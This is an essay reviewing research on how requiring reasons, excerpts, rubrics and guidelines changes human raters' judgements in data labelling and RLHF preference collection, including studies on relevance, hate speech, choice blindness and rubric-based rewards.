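Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list studies in which accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. In other studies, it made people stick with failing investments, pay attention to uninformative details, or accept arguments that only sounded good. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising professionals in a simulated meeting sometimes emphasised information that would be acceptable to the people they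 answered to rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists flawed performance evaluations, which are a type of rating, among the negative effects of accountability.

Raters seldom work under the favourable conditions. OpenAI's raters had read the company's guidelines, and the company had screened them partly by whether they agreed with its researchers, so they knew a good deal about what their audience thought. If such a rater has to write a reason, she has an incentive to choose a verdict whose reason the company will accept. Asking for the reason only after she has committed to a verdict would avoid that pressure on the verdict, but she would probably defend it rather than reconsider it.

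What people must answer for also matters. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish holding people accountable for how they reached a judgement from holding them accountable for whether it turned out right. Rewarding a sound process can encourage people to merely appear rigorous, while rewarding results can punish them for bad luck. In a long forecasting experiment, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) found that people accountable for both process and results were more accurate than those accountable only for process. A developer could similarly check raters' verdicts as well as their reasons on factual questions. Questions of taste may have no correct answer, in which case a reviewer can check only the reasons.

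### When reasons do no harm

Giving reasons seems to change people's judgements less when they know the subject. Wilson and colleagues divided their students by how many art courses they had taken and compared the average ratings of the posters.

| | Paintings: no reasons, reasons | Humorous posters: no reasons, reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer art courses | 7.39, 5.56 | 3.63, 6.08 |
| More art courses | 6.25, 6.50 | 4.17, 4.97 |

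Giving reasons reversed the order of preference among students with little training, while those with more training kept the same order. Only 35 students supplied information about their training, and the difference between the two groups could be chance, but an earlier study of political attitudes had found the same pattern. The researchers attribute it to experts having beliefs about a subject that fit together, so that whichever one comes to mind supports the same judgement. Expertise may also supply vocabulary. Newell and Shanks note that professional tasters can name distinctions that most people can taste but not describe.

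Giving reasons should also do little harm when there are only a few plausible reasons and they are the right ones. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people like for reasons they can easily name. Similarly, deliberation did not make ratings of the flats with three attributes any less steady. Much of what raters judge is like this. If an answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, "the dose is wrong" is easy to write and is the actual reason to reject the answer, and having to write it down may make a rater more likely to check the dose. Judging the tact of a refusal is more like judging the Monet, especially for a rater who has never had to describe tact.

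In another study by Wilson's group, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as those who did so once, so more reflection of the same kind isn't an obvious remedy. Paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it does not seem to change attitudes in the same way. For qualities like warmth or humour, a developer could ask the rater to reread both answers and notice her reaction, and ask for reasons only when she is judging claims she can check.

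But some first reactions are not worth protecting. Halberstadt and Wilson (2008), in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, point out that prejudice and irrelevant information can contaminate people's intuitions without their noticing. If a rater marks down a reply because its dialect sounds uneducated to her, then raises her rating when she can't write a reason she would stand by, the new rating is better.

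## Written rationales in data labelling

The jam and poster experiments asked people to explain their tastes. Researchers who collect labelled data often ask for reasons to discourage careless work instead, and on tasks with a correct answer the results have been more encouraging. A developer who wants reasons could ask raters to do any of four things:

- mark the passage that supports their verdict
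- write an explanation in their own words before giving the verdict
- write one after giving it
- read an explanation by someone else or by a language model

### Copying out the evidence

In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) tested how asking for supporting passages affects people's judgements of web pages. The paper extends work the group first published in 2016 and covers more than 10,000 judgements by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers rated how relevant a page was to a search topic, such as adopting a dog. In one version of the task they gave only a rating, and in another they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers compared the ratings with official ones from TREC, a US programme for testing search engines.

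| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa: 0 is chance, 1 is complete) | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came from having to provide one. It cost little time. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds on average with the excerpt and 27 without. (When Zaidan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2007, to help train a classifier of film reviews, it doubled the time their raters took.)

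Kutlu and colleagues think requiring an excerpt makes people work harder and cheat less. Someone who clicks at random would have to find a believable excerpt for a random answer, which takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly. Workers also know that an excerpt is easy to check. Suppose half the ratings in the task without excerpts were random clicks, which are right half the time, and the other half came from careful people who are right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy would be 65%. If requiring an excerpt made the random clickers careful or drove them away, accuracy would rise to 80%, even though the careful workers' answers stayed the same.

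The explanation fits the arithmetic, but it remains a guess because nobody observed the workers. Both versions paid five cents, and some people may have avoided the one that looked like more work. Experience doesn't seem to account for the gain, since experienced workers did a similar share of both tasks and newcomers improved too. The agreement scores are also odd, because workers who were right 65% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would have a kappa of about 0.09, not 0.61. If they had shared most of their mistakes, a majority vote of five workers could hardly have reached 84%, so the accuracy figures are probably more reliable than the agreement scores.

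Explanations in workers' own words have a weaker record than excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues in which asking for written justifications did not by itself raise accuracy. In a 2016 study by Drapeau and colleagues, workers justified an answer, read an argument for the opposite one and then reconsidered. This generally made them more accurate, but spending the same money on more ordinary labels would have worked better. One likely reason for the difference is that workers have to go back to the page to find an excerpt but can write "this seems relevant" without reading further.

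### What a rater cannot quote

Relevance suits this method because it has something close to a right answer. TREC's assessors judge whether a page is on the topic, regardless of what the searcher already knows. When one of the researchers rated 200 of the pages without seeing the official judgments, the researcher's ratings agreed with them 95% of the time on whether a page was relevant. There is no such standard for whether a condolence message is warm enough, so nobody could tell whether an excerpt had made ratings of it more accurate or only more alike.

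Even in web search, where one good passage can prove that a page is relevant, a verdict of "irrelevant" was hard to support because no passage can prove that the rest of the page is irrelevant. Some workers who had rejected a page pasted in text about its main topic, and others wrote "N/A".

Raters of model answers would face a similar imbalance. They can quote a false claim or an insult, but not a missing warning or kindness throughout the reply. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when answers have both strengths and weaknesses, raters judge by whichever quality is salient. Requiring an excerpt would make quotable qualities salient, so a careful rater might start to favour answers with one impressive sentence. This effect is different from deterring people who click at random. These experiments could not have detected such a shift in careful raters because they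 scored every change against the official verdict.

### Reasons from the text and reasons from life

Before raters see any items, a developer can also influence the reasons they give. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate how harmful they found 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. One post read, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

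Before rating, 60 of the raters read about a contested situation, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants, and then discussed it with a language model. The model asked up to five questions about their own lives and turned the answers into a short first-person story, which they could reopen as they worked. The other 44 rated the posts without this step. Everyone wrote at least 50 words about each rating, in reply to the same prompt, which invited them to mention their identity or experience. Because both groups wrote reasons, the experiment can test the effect of the conversation but not the effect of writing reasons.

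Munir and colleagues coded 240 of the explanations, ten each from 24 people:

| | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason drew on the rater's own experience, group or knowledge of such talk | 20.8% | 50.8% |
| Reason appealed only to the literal wording | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Rater committed to a single reading | 64.2% | 70.8% |
| Rater acknowledged more than one reading | 16.7% | 16.7% |

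The conversation also spread the ratings out. Their entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives a post the same rating and 2.32 bits if the five possible ratings are equally common, rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. People read the same post in different ways but were as sure as before.

Overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.11 to 0.07. Both figures are close to chance, partly because the researchers chose posts they expected people from different backgrounds to read differently. The fall came from the posts on religion and gender, which had only 12 raters in each group. Agreement rose slightly on the immigration posts, which had more than half of all the raters.

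Some of the new reasons may have come from the procedure rather than from the raters' lives. Only people in the conversation group knew that the study was about lived experience. Two of the 12 raters whose explanations the researchers coded ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. Of the 12 stories the researchers checked, five included something the conversation did not support, so a rater could have been drawing on the model's version of her life. Explanations with no detectable connection to the story drew on experience 30% of the time, which was not reliably more often than without a conversation.

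Raters gave very different reasons depending on what they had done before being asked for them. This resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, in which people respond with whatever consideration is on their minds. Asking for reasons also need not make raters agree more. Web workers who had to quote a page agreed more because they all looked for evidence in the same text, whereas people who had just talked about their lives each had different material to draw on. A developer who wants raters to apply company policy should avoid the conversation about their lives, but one who wants to know how different groups interpret a post might find it useful, provided the stories are accurate.

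### Explaining a choice already made

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether a written reason shows that the rater thought about her choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of model answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, Wu secretly switched the answers, so that the page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had selected.

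In 91% of the 200 switches, the participant didn't mention in the explanation that anything was wrong. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information". Explanations of switched answers were as long as explanations of unswitched ones and took about as long to write.

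Wu counted a switch as detected only if the participant's explanation mentioned it, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switching at some point. Some explanations described the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Many of the original preferences were probably weak, since participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Still, a developer who read the explanations to check the ratings would have seen little wrong with most of them.

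If a rater can't go back, an explanation written after a choice can't change that choice, but it might affect later ones. Wu cites an experiment with photographs of faces in which people who were misled about their choice carried the false preference into later choices. A rater who has just defended an answer for being concise may look for concision in the next pair, much as the students in Falk and Zimmermann's experiments stuck to their earlier answers.

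Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, though the experiment did not test this. No labelling study seems to have compared explanations written before and after the rating on the same items. In the poster experiment, ratings closely followed the reasons people had just written, which suggests that asking for reasons first is risky on questions of taste. On questions of fact, asking first at least gives raters a chance to notice a mistake.

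### Reading someone else's reasons

Developers can also give raters a ready-made explanation. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to everyday questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each answer came with an argument for it, an argument against it or both, all written by GPT-4o. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument against "bedroom" was that people in many households share one, which adds no information about the person in the question.

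| Average rating | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 |
| Social situations, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| General knowledge, correct answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 |
| General knowledge, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but slightly lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. The difference could also come from the raters, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. That doubt doesn't apply to the gap between the last two columns, where ratings of the same answers differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points depending on which argument people read.

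Showing raters the same explanation can make them agree more often. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked 11 volunteers whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Some saw only the caption, and others also saw key words and a short explanation from GPT-3.5. The share of posts with unanimous labels was eight percentage points higher in the group that saw the explanations.

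The volunteers' labels had also moved closer to the model's. They could not see the model's verdict, but the explanation often made it easy to guess. Two legal experts without explanations matched the verdict on 77.5% of posts, while two others with explanations matched it on 92%. Four volunteers without legal training worked both without and with explanations, and their agreement with the model rose from 78.5% to 87%, although they called almost the same share of posts sponsored each time. The researchers had told the model to lean towards "sponsored" when in doubt, so the extra agreement may partly reflect that instruction.

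More agreement of this kind need not mean better judgement. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. If both follow a model that is right 80% of the time, they agree on everything but are no more accurate. Bertaglia and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They could check accuracy only on posts openly declared as advertisements, where it rose by three percentage points.

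Reading another person's reason can improve judgement, though. In a third version of the web-search task, Kutlu and colleagues showed workers a page along with an earlier worker's rating and excerpt. These reviewers corrected 82% of the earlier mistakes and introduced no new ones. One earlier worker had marked a page "definitely not relevant" to adopting a dog but quoted its appeal for people to adopt rescue dogs, and the reviewer caught the mistake. An excerpt is part of the evidence, so a reviewer can use it to reject the rating it came with, which is harder to do with a fluent argument about what might be true.

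To test whether explanations improve raters' judgment or just give them a shared argument to repeat, a developer could include items with known answers and attach misleading explanations to some of them. Raters who are judging better should resist the misleading explanations. The developer could also give different groups of raters different explanations of the same item. If agreement rises only among raters who read the same explanation, they are probably repeating its argument.

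### Preference datasets that ask for reasons

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released what they believed was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. Raters at a data supplier first scored two answers separately on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. They then said which answer was better and by how much, from "slightly" to "much", and wrote a justification. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers.

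These raters scored both answers on a fixed list of qualities before they wrote anything. Their final preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. The scores and preferences may both reflect the same sound judgement, or raters may have wanted their preferences to fit the scores they had just given. Because everyone wrote a justification, the dataset can't show how their choices would have differed without one.

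The published filter uses the ratings rather than the text. For each pair of answers, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to each other, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose four raters give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the filter drops the pair. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Dropping pairs with an average close to zero raised it to 0.88. The filter didn't make any rater more consistent, and it can't distinguish carelessness from unusual taste.

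Written reasons could help make that distinction, but automatic methods have had mixed success. Kutlu and colleagues tried keeping only the ratings whose excerpts overlapped with other workers' excerpts, which raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. In their 2018 follow-up study, the same kind of filter lowered accuracy. Applied to preferences, the filter would also discard the one rater who noticed a problem that everyone else missed.

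The written rationales did not help to train reward models either. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write a justification and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A version that learned only to name the better answer scored 90.0%, and models that learned from the numerical ratings scored between 91.5% and 94.1%.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) limited justifications to one or two sentences, less than half the length of earlier ones. About half contained words associated with correctness, such as "accurate", and 31% mentioned length or detail. Raters mentioned complexity more often when they were judging code, probably because the guidelines for code stressed readability. The earlier, longer justifications mentioned every quality more often. How often raters mention a quality therefore depends on how much space they have and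 what their instructions emphasise, as well as on what they care about.

### What raters read before they choose

Tracking how people read gives some evidence that doesn't depend on their explanations. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had three people compare each of 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The screen blurred the text except where the reader placed the mouse, so the computer could record which words the reader looked at and for how long.

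Raters reread something in 54% of comparisons. In 38% they reread the answer they later chose, and in 25% the one they later rejected. They also skipped more words in the rejected answer, mostly near the end. Many seem to have decided partway through. A rater who then writes that the rejected answer "never gives a source" may not have read far enough to know.

Raters who reread were more likely to agree with each other, while slower readers and those who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree. Reading more of the text made no difference. After choosing an answer, raters also picked a reason, such as "more accurate" or "more concise", from a short menu. Those who picked the same reason agreed slightly more often, but the difference could have been chance.

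These are correlations, and a difficult pair could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. Rereading the chosen answer last might be a final check, or it might strengthen a preference that was still forming. The blurred text also slowed people down, which some disliked.

A developer could use the same interface to test how requiring reasons affects raters. If raters who must supply an excerpt read further into both answers, the requirement is making them more careful. If they read no more than before but spend longer on sentences they could quote, the requirement has probably changed what they are judging.

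## Rubrics and the move from overall preference to stated criteria

A rater who has to give a reason still decides for herself which reasons count. With a rubric, someone else lists the qualities that matter before she sees the answer, and usually decides how much each one is worth. Her verdict then becomes a sum:

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

A weighted rubric multiplies an answer's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, calls this "rate-weight-sum" and contrasts it with holistic grading, in which the grader first forms a view of the whole piece and then mentions criteria to explain it. With a weighted sum, the grader makes several small judgements, and the overall judgement is calculated from them.

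### What the list leaves out

Suppose someone has failed a driving test for the fourth time and asks a chatbot what to do next. A rater scores the reply using a rubric that covers accuracy, completeness and clarity, each out of 10. The rater also cares about tact, which isn't on the rubric.

| | Accuracy (×5) | Completeness (×3) | Clarity (×2) | Rubric total | Tact | Total with tact (×4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
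| Answer A | 8 | 6 | 8 | 74 | 9 | 110 |
| Answer B | 8 | 9 | 8 | 83 | 3 | 95 |

B scores 9 points higher than A on the rubric. If the rater gives tact a weight of 4, she prefers A by 15 points, and any weight above 1.5 would reverse the order. Raters who all follow the rubric will agree on B, so the developer sees no disagreement that might suggest the rubric is missing something.

A rubric can also correct a rater's mistaken preference. Suppose someone asks how hot the inside of a roast chicken should get. One answer gives 50°C, which is unsafe, in several polished paragraphs. The other gives only the figure 74°C. A hurried rater may give polish a weight of 7 and accuracy a weight of 3 without realising it. If the long answer scores 9 for polish and 1 for accuracy, and the short one scores 3 and 10, the long answer wins 66 to 51. If a rubric sets the weights at 8 for accuracy and 2 for polish,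 the short answer wins 86 to 26.

Both rubrics changed which answer won. The second rater would presumably agree that good paragraphs don't make up for a dangerous temperature, but the first would not agree that tact is irrelevant. Anthropic's raters, who often preferred answers with links that didn't work, were probably more like the second. They would have clicked the links if a criterion had required them to work.

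Adding up scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness. In *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trained raters scored AI-edited images from 1 to 4 on how well they followed the editing instruction and on how good they looked. An image that scores 4 and 1 beats one that scores 2 and 2 if the developer adds the scores, but loses if only the lower score counts. The researchers tried both methods. Raters agreed more about instruction-following (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67) than about looks (0.60), a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

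Some pairs of images tied overall because one image followed the instruction better and the other looked better. Wu and colleagues gave the reward model each of these pairs twice, labeling a different image the winner each time. The opposite labels pull the two total scores together, so the pair stays roughly tied, but the developer at least knows that the tie came from a trade-off rather than from two similar images.

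### Personal opinion or imposed standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a written standard changes agreement between raters. The study randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
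|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question | Detailed guidelines; ignore your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who were asked about "criteria" and given a short definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave personal opinions. Röttger and colleagues infer that the first group fell back on their own views. Only the detailed guidelines increased agreement. The researchers had picked posts on which three earlier labellers had split two to one, so there was plenty of disagreement to remove.

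They compared how often people agreed, not which posts changed labels. A rough calculation from the two agreement measures puts the less common label at about 20% of all labels in the first two groups and about 17% in the third. If the same label was less common in all three groups, the guidelines hardly changed how many posts people called hateful, though they could still have changed which ones.

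Röttger and colleagues think either approach is fine if the developer chooses it deliberately. Inviting opinions shows the range of views, as Coyne's "evidence" role requires, while imposing a standard produces labels for a model that has to apply one policy. They criticise datasets that do neither, because vague instructions produce a mixture of standards, as Coyne also warned. Imposing a standard also lets outsiders read the guidelines and object to them, which they can't do when each rater applies a private standard.

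### Is the feature there, or is the rule broken?

A developer with a written rule can ask raters whether an answer breaks it, or can ask whether the answer has the features the rule mentions and work out the verdict from those. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods give different results, although they ought to agree.

The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of raters said whether each feature was present in an item, without knowing about the code. The researchers counted a violation if a rater ticked any of the three. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict.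 Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item under each method.

Asking about features produced more violations in all four cases. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

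Part of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. If none of three features is present and a rater wrongly ticks each one 10% of the time, she will tick at least one 27% of the time. But people who judged whether the rule was broken also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. That comparison is imperfect, because someone who has just decided that a meal follows the rule has little reason to tick "high sugar". In a smaller check, however, asking about the features before the verdict instead of after it did not significantly change the verdict.

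The purpose of the question did not fully explain the difference either. Another group judged features after learning why the researchers were asking, for example to find out whether clothes could be worn in an office. Their labels still differed from those of people who judged the rule, and for comments the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they pass judgement. Someone could lose their home if a rater wrongly says that their dog breaks the rules, whereas wrongly calling the dog large is only a factual mistake.

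Models trained on the feature labels reproduced the difference and flagged too many violations. Using feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data.

Raters judging a chatbot may therefore apply a stricter standard when asked "Does this reply contain medical advice?" than when asked "Does this reply break the rule against medical advice?" DeepMind asked Sparrow's raters something closer to the second question. A developer who switches to the first because it sounds more objective may accidentally train a more cautious model.

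Researchers use the word "descriptive" in different ways. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for the feature labels and call the rule labels "normative", while Röttger and colleagues use it for personal opinions. In Balagopalan's sense, all three of Röttger's groups gave descriptive labels, since nobody asked them whether a post broke a website's rules.

### Copying the examples

Most rubrics and guidelines include examples, and people may learn more from these than the developer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at 14 datasets for testing language models. Online workers had written most of the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple word pattern, as did about 60% of the workers' questions. In one dataset, "What is the name" and close variants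 appeared in 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the questions.

The task itself might have suggested those patterns, so the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about duration that used "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Questions about who or what a text refers to that used "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

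The duration questions had ten different patterns without examples and four with them. The sample was only ten students, but the change is in the direction the larger comparison would suggest. Giving more examples doesn't seem to be enough, since several of the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had used relatively many. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, with a different random selection for each worker.

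These people were writing questions, not rating answers, and a rater has less room to imitate. She can still pick up a rule that nobody stated. If the better answer in all five of a rubric's examples happens to use bullet points, she may conclude that bullet points are good. Everybody who read the guidelines could pick up the same rule, as with a shared practice pair.

### What essay markers do with a scale

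Teachers and examiners have used scoring scales for far longer than AI developers have. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, asked four experienced markers to think aloud as they scored 24 scripts from an English test that Australia used in immigration decisions. The scale had four categories, each scored from 0 to 5. Lumley chose scripts that had received surprising scores, so the markers had more trouble than usual.

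The scale appeared to work, since about 89% of the markers' comments while scoring concerned features it mentioned, and the correlations between pairs of markers ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. But markers had trouble when the writing didn't fit the scale. One task asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, and two candidates instead explained why they deserved to win one. The category that applied combined relevance, clarity and vocabulary, but gave no help with an answer that was clear and slightly off the subject.

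All four markers had received training and notes on how to deal with relevance, and the notes recommended tolerance. One gave both pieces a 1, although she called the first "completely comprehensible" and thought the score for the second seemed harsh. Another gave the first piece a 2, then gave the second a 3 after comparing it with the first and noticing that it was longer, remarking "I don't like this criteria". The third did not object to the relevance of either piece, and the fourth objected only to that of the second.

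Lumley concludes that markers form an overall impression first and then use the wording of the scale to justify a score. If so, markers using a rubric still judge holistically but have to express that judgement in the rubric's terms. They still have to decide how to weigh relevance against clarity within a single category.

The scale also had no category for the quantity of ideas. One marker read a very short piece that was entirely appropriate to the task and decided it was "not full enough" in ideas to earn a 4. She counted quantity under a category that didn't mention it.

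The rater in the driving-test example could do the same. If she lowers the tactless answer's clarity score from 8 to 3, its total drops from 83 to 73, and the answer she prefers wins with 74. The totals now reflect her preference better, but the clarity score no longer measures clarity. A developer who uses the scores to improve the tactless answer will try to make it clearer rather than more tactful.

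Lumley's markers were not unusual. Erdosy (2001) cites an earlier observation by Vaughan that essay raters do not apply a fixed grid uniformly, even when they are instructed to use the descriptions on a scale.

Sadler argues that even if teachers never made mistakes, scoring by criteria would give many pieces of work a different grade than judging them as a whole, because a fixed list often misses what is special about a particular piece. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding. It assumes that each piece has a true quality that both methods are meant to capture, and Sadler admits that this raises the question of what that quality could be.

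He also leaves out some technical work, where the criteria cover everything that makes the work good. If a solution has to be correct, efficient and able to handle difficult cases, there may be nothing else to appreciate. Much of what people ask language models to do, such as fixing a program, is like this, though writing a eulogy is not.

Examiners have found a way to make holistic marking reliable without a rubric, although its unreliability is the usual argument for using one. In comparative judgement, markers see two essays at a time and say which is better. A statistical model like Bradley and Terry's then turns many of these verdicts into scores. In 2019, Verhavert and colleagues combined the results of 49 such assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37.

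That reliability belongs to the combined scores rather than to any one marker. Two markers may disagree about many pairs and still contribute to a stable ranking, because their individual tastes partly cancel out. With a rubric, reliability comes from each marker trying to suppress those tastes. This takes fewer judgements per answer, which suits RLHF developers because they rarely collect a dozen comparisons of the same answer. But comparative judgement shows that developers can get reliable rankings without stated criteria. Neither method guards against a bias that most markers share, such as a liking for long essays, unless the rubric happens to exclude it.

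### When principles conflict

Lists of principles often omit how much weight each principle should get. Suppose a user feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks a chatbot why. A rater may want the reply to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor and to avoid causing alarm. A list of possible causes that includes a brain tumour is accurate but alarming.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often this happens and which principles take priority. They used two public datasets of human preferences about safety, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University (PKU), and 21 principles from a project that had asked members of the public for rules. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference.

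The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they agreed or had no bearing on the choice. When the principles agreed on an answer, human raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU's.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which seems too strong. The raters had never seen the 21 principles. "Agreement" could mean that one principle favoured an answer and the other 20 favoured neither, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. A rater who went against the principles may have been careless, or may have valued something the principles didn't cover, as in the driving-test example.

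The researchers gave each principle a weight to describe what raters did when principles conflicted, using the same formula that reward models use for answers. Anthropic's raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect from data about harm.

No principle won every time. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that raters were making full use of their freedom, but a perfectly systematic rater would produce the same result. If she counts safety twice as much as helpfulness, she will still choose an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less safe, as OpenAI's guidelines told the InstructGPT raters to do. Knowing which principle won doesn't show whether the rater was inconsistent, because the size of the difference on each principle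 also matters.

Reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. The two that the researchers trained on Anthropic's data ranked 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the raters. For the language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, up from 69% and 39% before that training. The language models were asked which of two answers was better, so their results don't show what they would have written themselves. Still, a developer who gets raters to apply a list of priorities can't assume that the finished model will rank principles in the same order.

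### Letting raters write the list

Raters could write their own criteria if the trouble with a rubric is that someone else wrote it. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students wrote several criteria for each prompt in their own words. They then independently judged pairs of outputs, including text, images, video and sound, by one criterion at a time. The same pair can have different winners under different criteria, and nobody has to decide how much each criterion counts.

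Writing criteria didn't remove disagreement. Jin and colleagues first discarded 23% of items because the criteria were invalid, then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. Fewer than two-thirds of the items remained, even though the judges were three people from the same field working from detailed guidelines. The study had no group without criteria, so it can't show whether writing them helped.

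People may also be better at judging cases than at stating the rules behind their judgements. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with a project to label what tutors do in recorded lessons. Two experts had met weekly for six months to label examples, argue about them and revise a written set of rules. The researchers had six language models apply the earliest version of those rules to thousands of remarks. They then asked experts for help where the models disagreed, and a language model rewrote the rules using the experts' input.

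| Source of the rules | How often models using them matched the experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Experts' own rules, after six months | 57.8% |
| Experts' answers to questions about the rules (best version) | 60.5% |
| Experts' labels for difficult cases, with reasons | 64.9% |

Rules drawn from the experts' judgements of difficult cases did better than the rules the experts wrote in their meetings during those six months. The written rules should have had an advantage, because the correct answers were labels the experts had agreed on in the same period. Those who answered questions had to describe the rules without seeing the lessons, which seems to have been harder than labelling a particular remark.

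Language models applied all the rules, so another possible explanation is that they follow rules written by a language model more easily. A test with human raters would settle that. The result still gives some support to Sadler's picture of holistic judgement, in which people judge first and find the criteria afterwards. A developer could have raters judge answers as a whole, ask them for reasons in the difficult cases, and build the rubric from those reasons.

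### Training a model on the list

In 2025, developers moved rubrics from the rater's screen into the training process. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test released that May, contains 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 doctors wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model then checks which criteria a reply meets. If the positive criteria for a conversation add up to 20 points, a reply that earns 15 of them but loses 6 for a dangerous omission scores 9 out of 20, or 45%.

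OpenAI found that, in judging whether a reply met particular criteria, its automatic grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. It did not test whether doctors would prefer the reply with the higher total score, which would reveal whether a criterion was missing.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues, used similar lists to train models. A second language model judged each reply, and the researchers turned its judgement into a reward either by adding up fixed weights for the criteria the reply met or by having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score. The overall score generally worked better. Models trained with rubrics also did better on HealthBench than models trained on a judge's overall score without a rubric. But HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so it rewards covering a list whether or not that helps the patient.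 Both the success and its limits fit with Lumley's finding that essay markers used the scale to guide their judgement rather than replace it.

EditReward used its reward model to select the best 20,000 examples from a larger set of edited images. An editing model trained on this selection scored 7.1 out of 10 on a separate benchmark, compared with 6.7 for one trained on the full set. This suggests that scores on two stated criteria can identify better training examples, although the reward model had learned partly from instructions in that benchmark.

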